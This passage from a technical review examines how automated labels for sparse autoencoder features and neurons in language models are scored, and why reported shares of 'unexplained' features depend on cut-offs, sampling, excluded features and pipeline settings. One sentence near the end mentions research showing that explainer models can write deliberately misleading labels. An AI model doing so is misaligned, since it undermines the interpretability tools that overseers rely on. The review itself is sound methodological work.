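| Meng and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | SAE feature | Inspection by hand | Coherent strongest examples | None reported (random sample of 200) | 77.5% |
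| Meng and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | SAE feature | Inspection by hand | Coherent examples and an accurate existing label | Same | 88.5% |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | Gemma 2 2B | SAE feature | Inspection by hand | No fault in the label | All but the first 50 labels | 38% |

The table's recent figures for neurons can't be compared directly with those for SAE features, because none of the recent neuron studies used the same test as any of the SAE studies. The apparent advantage of neurons therefore doesn't show that they are now easier to explain. A fair comparison would give both kinds of unit to the same explainer and scorer, with the same text. Arora and colleagues compared sparsity, which measures how many units are active, not whether anyone can describe them.

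The percentages for neurons and SAE features also have different denominators. A model has a fixed number of neurons, while researchers choose the size of an SAE's dictionary and can lose part of it during training. Two SAEs can therefore have similar percentages of interpretable features but very different totals. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), a language model graded a sample of 1,000 features from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as interpretable. Two SAE designs had about the same share of interpretable features, but one had about 4.5 times as many in total because far more of its features were still alive after training. The researchers had deliberately left out the part of the training objective that normally keeps features alive. When they included it, both designs kept at least 50,000 features.

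### How the cut-off moves the share

The two Boltz-1 rows come from the same answers about the same 141 features. Jedryszek and Crook count a feature as interpretable if Claude picks the intruder at least half the time, and 17 features pass, which leaves 124 unexplained. Their code also records whether Claude did significantly better than guessing. 61 features pass that test, which leaves 80 unexplained.

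Luck explains little of the difference. If none of the 141 features had a pattern, we would expect about seven at most to pass a test at the 5% level. So most of the 44 features that pass only the weaker test probably have a pattern that Claude can sometimes recognize.

With 42 trials, the median, a feature needs 14 correct answers to pass the significance test and 21 to reach an accuracy of 0.5. The significance test becomes easier to pass as the number of trials grows. With 1,000 trials, an accuracy of about 0.22 would be enough, since even a tiny advantage over guessing is then unlikely to be luck. A study could therefore reduce its share of unexplained features just by running more trials. The fixed cut-off of 0.5 avoids this problem, and Jedryszek and Crook use it for all their results.

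The share of text features counted as unexplained is just as sensitive to the cut-off. The quartiles of Paulo and colleagues' detection scores are 0.63, 0.74 and 0.85, and any of these would be a defensible cut-off. The same labels could therefore be reported as leaving 25%, 50% or 75% of features unexplained.

Some studies use two cut-offs and set aside the features that score in between. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), for example, takes its examples of low-scoring features from those at 0.6 or below and its examples of high-scoring features from those at 0.9 or above. This works well for choosing clear examples, but it can't show what share of features is unexplained, because many features score between the two cut-offs.

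### Errors from small tests

Even with an agreed cut-off, a short test will put some features on the wrong side of it. Suppose a study tests each label on 40 items, half of which activate the feature, and counts a feature as explained if the score is at least 0.6. A label then needs 24 correct answers. If the scorer has probability $q$ of answering each item correctly, and the answers are independent, the chance of passing is

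$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{j=24}^{40}\binom{40}{j}\,q^{j}(1-q)^{40-j}$$

A useless label has a $q$ of 0.5 and about a 13% chance of passing. A label with a true accuracy of 0.65, which is above the cut-off, has about a 20% chance of failing.

These errors don't cancel out. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 features, of which 300 have useless labels and 700 have labels with a true accuracy of 0.65. About 260 of the useless labels would fail, and so would about 140 of the others. The reported share of unexplained features would be 40% when the correct figure is 30%, and about a third of the features counted as unexplained would be wrongly counted.

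Testing each feature on more items would reduce the proportion misplaced, whereas testing more features would not. With 200 items per feature, as in Paulo and colleagues' detection test, a useless label passes only 0.3% of the time and the 0.65 label fails 6% of the time. In the imaginary dictionary, the reported share would fall to about 34%.

The calculation is optimistic in treating the scorer's luck on individual items as the only source of error. The random draw of examples can change a feature's score much more.

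### Features left out of the count

Researchers have to leave out features that fire too rarely to test. How many they leave out depends on how much text they use and how many examples they require. Van der Ben and colleagues used 320,000 tokens, in 10,000 sequences of 32, and wanted about 250 active features from each model. They sampled 300 candidates for Pythia-160M but 2,000 for Apertus-8B, because its features were active less often. Their results for Apertus-8B therefore describe roughly one candidate in eight.

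The choice of text also affects the count. On the Pile, 258 Pythia-160M features had at least one activating example, compared with 215 on Wikipedia. Requiring exactly ten examples per feature would have cut the number of Apertus-8B features by 51%.

An exclusion this large can change what a percentage means. If a study drops a fraction $d$ of features and a fraction $f$ of the rest fail, the share of all features without a passing label is

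$$U = d + (1-d)f$$

With $d$ at 0.51 and $f$ at 0.2, the study could report that 20% of features are unexplained, even though 61% have no passing label. Both numbers would be correct, because the 20% reflects label quality and the 61% reflects how much of the dictionary people can use.

Selecting features by some sign of quality has an even stronger effect. Jedryszek and Crook tested whether they could save money by testing only stable features, which reappear when they retrain the SAE from a different random start. Of the 17 features that met their stability threshold, eight (47%) failed the intruder test, compared with about 94% of the other 124. A simpler filter keeps a feature if at least half of the amino acids it fires on are the same type. It selected 25 features, and 44% failed.

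The same SAE and the same test give a failure rate of 88%, 47% or 44%, depending on which features are tested. Both filters are sensible ways to find features worth studying, but reporting the pass rate after filtering as a property of the whole dictionary would make the dictionary look more than four times as interpretable as it is.

The 88% also comes from a selected group of features, those between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency. Jedryszek and Crook chose this band because an earlier analysis had suggested that stability would be most useful there, and they warn readers to take that choice into account. An earlier comparison had covered a high-frequency band where almost no feature had a clear meaning, so including those features would probably have raised the failure rate.

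In other cases, researchers exclude features after scoring them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses SAEBench's labeling procedure to compare features that reappear across training runs with ones that don't. A perfect score was about 4.5 times as common among the features that reappeared. When the researchers then looked at what the labels describe, they kept only labels with a detection score above 0.7 to reduce noise. That is reasonable for a study of good labels, but it leaves out the features that were hardest to label. The cut-off may also be less strict than it looks, because a scorer that always answered "None" would pass it on SAEBench's usual mix of passages.

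Leaving out weak activations is a less obvious exclusion, because every neuron is still counted. Tigges and colleagues offer some justification for it. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model, its loss rose by only 2.9%, so average prediction quality depends mostly on the strong activations. But an average can hide occasional cases where a weak activation matters, so reports should state when a share is based on strong activations.

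### How pipeline settings change the result

van der Ben and colleagues also compared the combined effect of the four pipeline choices they varied with the effect of the SAE's design. The pipeline choices accounted for more of the variance in scores on every measure and for both models. The SAE's design mattered most for detection on Apertus-8B, where it accounted for 11% of the variance, but the choice of text collection alone accounted for 50%.

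The designs also ranked differently depending on the measure. On Pythia-160M, the largest difference was between a standard SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries of several sizes. The difference was 0.44 standard deviations in simulation, a small to medium effect, but 0.01 in fuzzing. If one design has a lower share of unexplained features on one text collection and one draw of examples, that is weak evidence that the design caused the difference.

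Across the four text collections, the average detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, while the average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. Scores for individual features varied much more than the detection average, so two runs could have the same failure rate, such as 30%, but different failing features.

The variance estimates are approximate and cover only one layer per model. The study also tested only whether scores are consistent, and even a perfectly consistent score could measure the wrong thing.

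Changing which model writes the labels and which one scores them can also change the scores substantially. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores for the 100 most important features of an SAE for Pythia-1.4B. With Qwen2.5-32B as the explainer and Mistral Small 24B as the scorer, the average AUC was 0.551, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. With the roles reversed, it was 0.669. If the cut-off were 0.6, a feature with the average score would count as unexplained in the first arrangement but not in the second.

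The researchers then trained an SAE in which the main direction of variation in the activations bypassed the dictionary. The averages rose to 0.732 and 0.743, so the choice of roles hardly mattered. This result comes from only one model, but it suggests that the choice of explainer and scorer may affect low scores most.

A single technical setting can ruin a test. Jedryszek and Crook checked their intruder test on 20 features that each respond to one type of amino acid, which should be easy. Claude's accuracy was 0.17, slightly worse than guessing, when it could write only 16 tokens per answer, and 0.97 when it could write 512. Changing the wording of the prompt had much less effect, with accuracy staying between 0.85 and 0.97. Without this check, the researchers could have concluded that almost nothing in the SAE was interpretable.

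They also found that the working version of the test mostly detects whether a feature fires on a consistent type of amino acid. A rule based only on the types of the marked amino acids, without a language model, passed 16 of the 17 features that Claude had passed. Failing the test therefore mainly means that a feature lacks this consistency, and the 88% is best read that way.

### Activity outside the dictionary

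All the SAE shares in the table concern features, so they leave out whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. One way to measure that loss is to replace the model's activations with the SAE's version and see how much worse the model predicts the next token:

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE} = \mathrm{CE}_{\text{rebuilt}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{original}}$$

CE is the cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that the model gives to the correct token. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured the increase in CE for several SAEs of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. For a standard SAE with 64 active features per token, the increase was 0.10. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual for this measure, that multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 0.9 on average.

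This measures how much worse the model's predictions get, and it can't be converted into a percentage of activity that the SAE missed. Some lost activity may have no effect on the next-token prediction, or may even make it worse. Zeng and colleagues found that their own SAE, which picks the most relevant layer for each token, lowered cross-entropy by 0.20 compared with the original activations. They argue that it filters out parts of the activations that don't help with prediction. The method also uses the correct next token when it picks the layer, so it may leak some information about the answer. In either case, predictions that are no worse than the original would not prove that the dictionary contains everything in the activations.

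If an SAE learned only simple patterns and left the difficult activity in its reconstruction error, nearly every feature would get a good label and the share of unexplained features would be low. A paper that reports this share should therefore also report the reconstruction error, and ideally the number of active features per token, since an SAE that is allowed to use more features can usually reconstruct more of the activity.

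### What a reported share needs to state

van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum checklist for papers that report labeling scores. It asks for the name, size and type of the text collection, the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them, the number of independent draws, and the explainer's name and version. It also asks for at least one measure of stability. They suggest treating scores as unreliable if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5. For lists of top features, the overlap between runs should be at least twice what chance would produce.

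The checklist is for scores in general, so a paper that reports a share of unexplained features should also give the cut-off and the score that guessing would get on the same test. It should name the scorer too, because results can change a lot when the explainer and scorer swap roles. Readers also need to know whether the unit is a neuron, a pole or a feature, how many test items each unit got, and how many units the researchers dropped at each stage and why.

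A usable report for an imaginary SAE might state that the dictionary has 16,000 features, that 1,600 fired too rarely to test, and that the researchers scored a random 500 of the rest on detection, using 200 passages per feature. Of those 500, 150 had a balanced accuracy below 0.7. A reader could then estimate that 30% of the testable features failed and that about 37% of the whole dictionary has no passing label. If the researchers also published every feature's scores from several draws, the reader could apply a different cut-off and see which features fail every time.

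## Features flagged as unexplained although an explanation exists

A feature can have a clear role in the model even if its activating passages have nothing obvious in common. The pattern may lie, for example, in what the model is about to output, or in text hundreds of tokens before the passage shown to the explainer. An "unexplained" flag on such a feature is spurious because the procedure missed a correct explanation.

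### Output features

The "reputation" feature from Paulo and colleagues is in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B and has a detection score of only 0.6. It promotes words about reputation and is active where they are likely to come next. Such words could come next in a report on a bank scandal, a restaurant review or the history of a university, even though these texts have no subject in common.

Paulo and colleagues define an output feature as one that causes an easily explained property of the model's output. If a feature promotes words related to reputation, for example, an explainer only has to notice that the words are related to describe its output, but would have to approximate how the model works out that such a word is likely to describe its inputs.

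In the same layer, fuzzing scores have a slight negative correlation with intervention scores, which test how well a label describes the effect of turning a feature up. So features with worse input labels tend to have slightly better output labels. The correlation is too weak to identify an output feature from a low fuzzing score alone.

Output features don't always get low scores. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B by hand and judged seven to be output features that the pipeline had described only by their inputs. One of them predicts a next token related to applications. The pipeline's label, which describes the inputs, scored 85.5% on detection, while a human expert's label, which describes the predicted token, scored 55%.

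At a cut-off of 0.7, this feature would count as explained under the pipeline's label but unexplained under the expert's, even though the expert identified what the feature does. Seven in 50 is therefore a rough estimate of how common output features are in that layer, and the share of spurious flags could be quite different.

### Labels from the output side

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to label a feature without text that activates it. Both give the explainer a list of tokens that the feature makes more or less likely.

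One method, VocabProj, uses the unembedding matrix, which the model itself uses to turn its final activation vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits. The method applies the matrix to the feature's direction:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

Here $v_f$ is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the rescaling the model performs just before this step, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest values in $w$ and the 50 with the lowest. The other method, TokenChange, raises the feature's activation while the model processes 32 random passages and lists the tokens whose logits change most on average.

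One feature in the study activates mainly on sentences about business and competition, and it promotes the concept of war. A label based only on the feature's inputs or only on its outputs would be misleading. Together, they suggest that the feature is for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether labels describe a feature's effect on the model's output. They amplified the labeled feature and two random ones, and a judge model picked which of the three resulting sets of texts fit the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. For SAE features in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads and adds to), the judge was right 49.2% of the time with labels from activating examples, 56.5% with VocabProj and 54.9% with TokenChange. The gain is modest, and the researchers describe the test as fairly noisy. Labels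 that drew on both activating examples and promoted tokens did better on both this test and a test of whether the label predicts what activates the feature.

Output-side labels are also available for features with no activating examples. In some Gemma 2 SAEs, up to 29% of features looked dead on Neuronpedia's text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features and tried about 1,600 prompts on each. Some prompts were sentences written to fit the label, and the rest were random combinations of tokens from the lists. At least one prompt activated the feature for 62% of the residual-stream features and 9.1% of the MLP-layer features.

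Those features are not dead, but one activation in 1,600 attempts is a weak test of a label. In 73% of the successes, the prompt was the start-of-text marker followed by one token from the lists, which puts the token in a position that occurs only once per document. Sentences written to fit the label accounted for 12% of the successes. The token lists were therefore a good source of activating inputs, but there is much weaker evidence that the labels describe how the features behave in ordinary text.

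These methods can describe only what the model's vocabulary can express. For example, Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect them to work poorly on features that encode a token's position.

### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, find a feature's role from the weights of the model and the SAE, without text or an explainer. They use both of the feature's vectors, the encoder vector that determines when it switches on and the decoder vector that it adds to the residual stream:

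$$l_E = w_{\text{enc}}W_E^{\top} \qquad\qquad l_U = \mathrm{FinalNorm}(w_{\text{dec}})\,W_U$$

$W_E$ contains the model's input vector for each token, so a high value in $l_E$ means the token should help activate the feature. A high value in $l_U$ means the feature promotes the token, as in VocabProj.

Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and vectors and its logits are concentrated on a few tokens. One such feature in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B has "freezer", "refrigeration", "chilled" and "ice" among its top tokens. An average of 24% of features per layer meet these criteria with $l_U$ in Gemma 2 2B, and 26% do in the 9B model.

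These shares depend heavily on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of each measure in one reference layer. The spelling measure also excludes some features whose obvious meaning may make them easy to label. For example, Liu and colleagues describe a feature that responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia", which would probably fail the spelling measure.

The features that pass do have the predicted effect. Liu and Deng set each feature's activation to zero on the prompt that activates it most, and did the same with a non-semantic feature of matched size that was active on the same token. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, removing the semantic feature changed the logit of its top token more than removing the non-semantic feature did.

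The weights also show a role that no list of tokens would reveal. Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes a query for the current token, compares it with a key for each earlier token, and takes most of its information from the best matches. A feature can change either one:

$$q = \mathrm{AttnNorm}(w_{\text{dec}})\,W_Q \qquad\qquad k = \mathrm{AttnNorm}(w_{\text{dec}})\,W_K$$

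A head in the next layer rescales its input with AttnNorm, then uses the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to compute queries and keys. Liu and Deng used these vectors to simulate how much attention each feature would give every other feature. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten other features receive more than 95% of its attention. Removing a query specialist changed the real attention pattern by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a matched feature. For features that attract attention as keys, the median ratios were 9 to 37.

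A feature that directs attention in this way could be active in many kinds of text and promote no particular words, so labels based on either its inputs or its outputs would look vague. Such features could plausibly be flagged as unexplained by mistake, but Liu and Deng's experiments don't measure whether they get low-scoring labels. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, some features that recognize particular input tokens also help direct attention, and they can play a larger role in it than other features do.

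### Dense features

Some features are active on 10% to 50% of all tokens. Their activating passages look much like a random sample of text, so an explainer can learn little from them. Some researchers have treated these dense features as a by-product of SAE training and added penalties to remove them.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense features reflect something in the model. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of all its dense features from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features still appeared. The results were the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense features.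 This is strong evidence that dense features reflect something in the model that is itself active most of the time.

Many dense features also come in opposite pairs. Sun and colleagues measured this by comparing each feature $i$ with every other feature $j$:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\;\cos\big(w_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}, w_{\text{enc}}^{(j)}\big)\cdot\cos\big(w_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}, w_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}\big)$$

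If both vectors of one feature point nearly opposite to those of another, both cosines are close to −1 and $s_i$ is close to 1. Most features that are active on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9.

Most SAEs don't allow negative activations, so they need a pair of features to represent a quantity that may be positive or negative, one for each half of the scale. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains this split as a consequence of an optimal dictionary, and notes that the pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative activations. A standard pipeline labels the two features separately, so it never shows the explainer the whole scale.

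Sun and colleagues sorted the dense features of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using a separate automated test for each.

| Class | What the features track | Cut-off | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 in size | Layer 5, 4341: starts of sentences |
| Context-binding | The current topic within a text | More than 75% of changes under steering in the intended direction | Layer 13, 15275 and 11449 |
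| Nullspace | Parts of the activation vector with little direct effect on the next token | More than 20% of the encoder vector in the ten directions that affect the output least | Layer 25, 14325: certainty of predictions |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the top 100 promoted or suppressed tokens | Layer 25, 15287: "R" |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | AUC above 0.75 | Layer 2, 15089 |
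| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 | – |

Inserting extra line breaks did not affect one paragraph-tracking feature in layer 5, so the feature seems to track real paragraphs and not just formatting. It makes sense for such features to be dense, because a model can use its position in the sentence or paragraph at every token, for instance to predict a period.

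Alphabet features are output features. Feature 15287 is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. An explainer would easily see this in the list of affected tokens but would find almost no clue to it in the passages that activate the feature. The test found 114 alphabet features in layer 25, of which 21 are dense. The others are often more specific, such as one for tokens that begin with "br".

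For nullspace features, even the list of promoted tokens is useless, because it mostly contains odd tokens that were rare in the training data. Sun and colleagues found the role of feature 14325 by removing its direction and measuring the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens. Removing it lowered the entropy, so the predictions became more certain.

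The mechanism probably involves the final rescaling step, in which the model divides its activation vector by a measure of the vector's size. If a feature adds length in directions that barely affect the output, rescaling shrinks the vector's other components and the predictions become less certain. When Sun and colleagues held the rescaling fixed, removing the direction had a much smaller effect, which supports this account. Some other nullspace features had almost no effect on entropy, so their role is still unclear.

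Dense features hardly affect the share of a dictionary that counts as unexplained. The 21 dense alphabet features are 20% of the dense features in layer 25, which implies that about 100 of the dictionary's 16,384 features are dense. Misclassifying all of them would change the share by less than one percentage point. But each one is active on at least a tenth of all tokens, so an average token activates at least ten of them. They therefore matter much more than their number suggests to someone trying to explain what the model is doing at a given token.

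### Features that change their meaning with the context

Context-binding features are harder to label because they may have no fixed meaning. They stay active over long stretches of text and seem to respond to a specific topic, but the topic differs between texts. For example, features 7541 and 2009 in layer 12 form an opposite pair. In one text, 7541 is active on facts about a casino and 2009 on the search for a buyer. In another, 7541 is active on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference.

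Sun and colleagues had a language model label feature 7541 from five examples at a time. When all five came from the same text, the labels were specific, such as the band Greta Van Fleet, the *Beautiful Creatures* books, or trauma and its effects on children's mental health. When the examples came from different texts, the model produced labels like "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". A standard pipeline samples examples from many texts, so it would tend to produce vague labels like this.

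Specific labels alone are weak evidence that a feature tracks a topic, because five examples from one text usually share a topic anyway. The researchers therefore tested whether the features affect what the model writes next. They gave Gemma 2 2B at least 400 tokens of a text and collected the phrases on which each feature in a pair had been active. The model then continued the text once normally and once steered toward each feature. To steer, they removed both features' directions from the activations and added one back at twice its earlier strength in that text. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which feature's phrases each continuation was closer to, or answered that it was unclear.

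For the pair of features 15275 and 11449 in layer 13, 81.5% of the changes in the judge's verdict went in the intended direction. The two features tracked children's mental health and mentions of a podcast in one text, and promotions at the restaurant chain Dave & Buster's and financial measures in another.

For the 11 pairs with the best steering results, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the example phrases came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. If a feature stood for one recognizable concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, its phrases from any text should have helped the judge.

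Some of the increase may occur because phrases from the same text resemble its continuation more closely. Running the comparison on ordinary features would show how much. Sun and colleagues also can't rule out that each feature represents an abstract property that neither people nor language models recognize. But steering brought up the specific topics of the text, which is consistent with the features tracking the current topic.

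If that idea is right, a fixed label is the wrong form of explanation for feature 7541. A correct description would be something like "one of the two topics that this text moves between", and the reader would have to identify the topic in each text. A scorer working with short passages from unrelated texts couldn't do that, so the correct description would probably fail detection and fuzzing.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, give another reason to expect such features. They distinguish value-like features, which are tied to fixed information such as a city's country, from pointer-like features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt contains. In one of their tasks, the model sees a sequence of random words, then part of it again, and has to produce the word that came next the first time. A feature that helps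 with this copying would promote a different word in every prompt.

To measure a feature's effects, they removed it in many contexts and recorded the change in the model's logits each time:

$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi\big(\hat{h}_{j\downarrow}^{(c)}\big) - \phi\big(\bar{h}^{(c)}\big)$$

Here $\bar{h}^{(c)}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activations in context $c$, $\hat{h}_{j\downarrow}^{(c)}$ is the same reconstruction without feature $j$, and $\phi$ runs the rest of the model and returns the logits. Because both terms use the reconstruction, the SAE's error does not distort the comparison.

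Most pointer-like features had scattered effects that no small set of directions could account for. Value-like features had more orderly effects, but these still usually covered several directions. The copying task yielded only four or five features in each of three SAEs with about 65,000 features, so such features may be rare. Hoang and colleagues also looked for them in prompts that the model had answered correctly, which is weaker evidence of a role than a direct test of the copying.

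These findings show a limit of output-side labels. TokenChange averages a feature's effect over random prompts, so if the word the feature promotes depends on the prompt, the effect will mostly cancel out. The feature would then look unexplained from both the input and output sides.

### Patterns longer than the example window

Paulo and colleagues' pipeline gives the explainer passages of 32 tokens. Feature 697 in layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B tracks the distance from the start of the text, and a passage that short from the middle of a document contains no direct evidence of that distance. Sun and colleagues found this kind of feature by running 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each through the model and comparing the activations along each dense feature's direction with the token's position.

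Features for copying would have a similar problem. They depend on an earlier occurrence of the same words, which may be far outside the window. The explainer would then receive passages about different things, with no evidence that each one repeats earlier text.

Both the explainer and the scorer would need longer passages. If the scorer were given the correct label "tokens late in a long text" but a short passage, it could only guess where the feature activates.

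Paulo and colleagues point out that the resulting bad labels are easy to filter out because scoring takes little compute. Filtering protects users from wrong labels, but it also groups long-range features with features that have no pattern. Slightly changing the passage length made little difference to their scores. This suggests that few features need just a little more context, but it leaves open how many need hundreds of tokens. Recording each activation's position in its document would take little compute and would reveal at least the features that track position.

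### Patterns the explainer overlooks

Explainers sometimes miss a pattern even when the examples contain enough information to identify it. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked one feature that is active on tokens ending in "u", which the pipeline had labeled as detecting "short substrings". Such patterns are hard for language models to detect from a few examples because they process whole tokens, not letters, though a person might see the pattern immediately.

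Another of their features responds to nouns related to television, but the pipeline attributed its activity to the preposition "on". The mistake is understandable because the words often occur together. Their agent, which could write its own test sentences, labeled the feature correctly. The same model wrote both sets of labels, so the difference came from the agent's ability to experiment.

Like the work of Han and colleagues, *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) uses agents that test and revise their labels. It applies them to features that are difficult to interpret. The agents' labels predicted activations 7.7% more accurately than those from existing methods. One feature had seemed opaque to the researchers until an agent found that it is active on tokens that express conceptual parallelism. Such results are a good reason to doubt an "unexplained" classification based on a single labeling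 attempt, though a 7.7% gain would leave many difficult features below a typical cut-off.

### When the flag is right

Some flagged features do lack a coherent pattern, as experts who inspect them by hand often conclude. Sun and colleagues' six classes account for less than half of the dense features, and they don't claim that the rest are all meaningful. Some may be noisy mixtures of ordinary sparse features. Others may combine two real signals, since an SAE can reconstruct the same activations from different sets of directions, and its training does little to favor the ones that the model uses. The retraining experiment shows that the dense part of the activations is real, but the individual features could still divide it incoherently.

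An SAE can also split an ordinary concept between two features along an arbitrary boundary, which Kim and colleagues call "incoherent splitting". For example, two features might each respond to a different set of about half the words for weather. An explainer could correctly label both features "weather", but each label would wrongly predict activity on the other feature's words. A better explainer could not fix this, because no rule determines which words belong to which feature.

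*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also suggests that some low scores are caused by the dictionary. Scores rose in Pythia-1.4B when the main direction of variation bypassed the dictionary, and they also rose in GPT-2, two other Pythia models and Qwen 2.5 7B, whichever of two language models wrote the labels. Since the labeling method stayed the same, the new dictionaries probably contained features that were easier to describe.

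Parkhamchuk and Payne found a similar result. They grouped 27 features by the share of total activation that falls on the most common token. The best label from any method averaged 91.6% for the features with the highest concentration and 76.7% for those with the lowest, even though people, an agent and the standard pipeline had all tried to label them. This is weak evidence of a real limit on how well features can be labeled, because each of these two groups had only five features and some good labels score low.

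Finding out what a feature does may not produce a usable label. The principal-component features reconstruct the direction in which the model's activations vary most, which explains why the SAE learned them, but Sun and colleagues still could not say what most of them mean. Similarly, a user who knows that a feature redirects one attention head still doesn't know which texts will activate it.

A feature can remain puzzling even when its input and output are both described well. Liu and colleagues examined 215 features whose input and output descriptions had both passed their tests, and could not establish any connection between the two in 7% of them. One feature in layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B responds to "progress" and related words, and turning it up promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". A label that included both facts would be accurate but would not explain why they belong to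 one feature.

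## Labels that pass the test and hide what a feature does

Researchers may re-examine a feature flagged as unexplained, but they usually won't check one with a plausible label and a good score, because a dictionary has far too many features to check them all. If the label is misleading, someone looking for a particular behavior may overlook the relevant feature, or rely on one that stays inactive when the behavior occurs.

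If a feature is labeled "deception", the label could be wrong, for example because the feature responds to the word "trick" in any sense, including card tricks. The label could be too general, if the feature responds only to financial fraud. Or the label could be correct, but the feature might miss many cases of deception that look just like the ones that activate it. A better explainer could replace a wrong label or narrow a general one, but it could do little about a feature whose gaps follow no rule, because no short label would describe them.

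### Wrong labels

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for single features of Gemma 2 9B that could classify the examples in each of 113 datasets. In a dataset about countries, one feature separated the Italian examples from the rest almost perfectly (AUC 0.989). GPT-4o had labeled it "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search of the labels for Italy would have missed it. The researchers noticed the mistake because they started from a concept and looked for a matching feature, whereas a labeling pipeline starts from the feature.

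Other labels are wrong because they describe a meaning when the feature responds to a spelling pattern. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to replicate Anthropic's work on SAE features with public tools and Llama 3.1 8B. One feature labeled "references to coffee" also fires on "coffin", so it seems to respond to the token "coff". When they turned the feature down, the model finished a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, supposedly about Morocco, fires on "morsel" and "morals". A third, labeled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also fires on a photographer's exposure settings.

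Standard scoring would probably miss these errors, because random passages seldom contain "coffin" or "morsel". Another feature, labeled as mentions of climate change, is active on more than 96% of tokens. Almost any passage activates it, so there is hardly any text for testing whether the label correctly predicts when the feature is inactive.

Because Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, their study shows that such errors exist but not how common they are. They also found features whose labels held up, including one for regret and mourning and one for list-making.

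Two hand checks of labels for Gemma 3 27B features reached very different results. Meng and colleagues found that about half of the features with a coherent pattern had inaccurate labels. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, checked 60 features from four layers and found that 92% of the labels described the strongest examples at least partly. Karne used a looser standard, accepting partial fits, and took the features from a much smaller dictionary. Karne also selected features that respond to the same content in two languages, which probably favors features that are easy to label.

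Researchers have also shown that explainers can write deliberately misleading labels.

### Labels that are too general

A label that is too general is harder to notice, because it may accurately describe the feature's strongest examples. In one test by Ronge and colleagues, a feature labeled "words related to coffee" fired on "frappuccino" and "arabica" but on none of the other coffee terms they tried.

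The researchers also tested whether labels can distinguish similar features. Layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B has five features with labels about coffee, which variously mention wine, cafés, coffee-related experiences and cultural significance. For each feature, they chose ten words that fit its label especially well, such as "WiFi" for the café feature and "Pinot Noir" for the one about wine and coffee. They then measured how strongly each feature responded to each list, after rescaling the activations to make them comparable.

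If the labels captured real differences, each list should have activated its own feature most. That happened for only two of the five lists. The list for cultural significance, for example, activated the general coffee feature almost four times as strongly as the feature it was written for. Someone who relied on the labels to monitor or change how the model writes about coffee culture would have picked the wrong feature.

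The wine-and-coffee feature turned out to depend mostly on the preceding words. It fires after "cup of" or "drank", even when the next word is "poison", but not on "coffee" alone. So its label is too general, since most mentions of coffee don't activate the feature, and it is also wrong to specify wine and coffee, since the drink can be something else.

The test used only ten words per feature, and the researchers chose the words themselves. Many were single terms without a surrounding sentence, which disadvantages features that need context. Still, users of a feature directory often choose features similarly, by reading labels and guessing which inputs fit.

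Vague wording makes some labels difficult to test. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 neurons contain the phrase "related to", according to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023). One label reads "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean pizza toppings or Italian food in general. Another is about sentence-ending punctuation, "specifically periods", so it is unclear whether question marks count. A scorer has to pick one reading, which may differ from that of someone who uses the label later.

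### Features that miss what their labels describe

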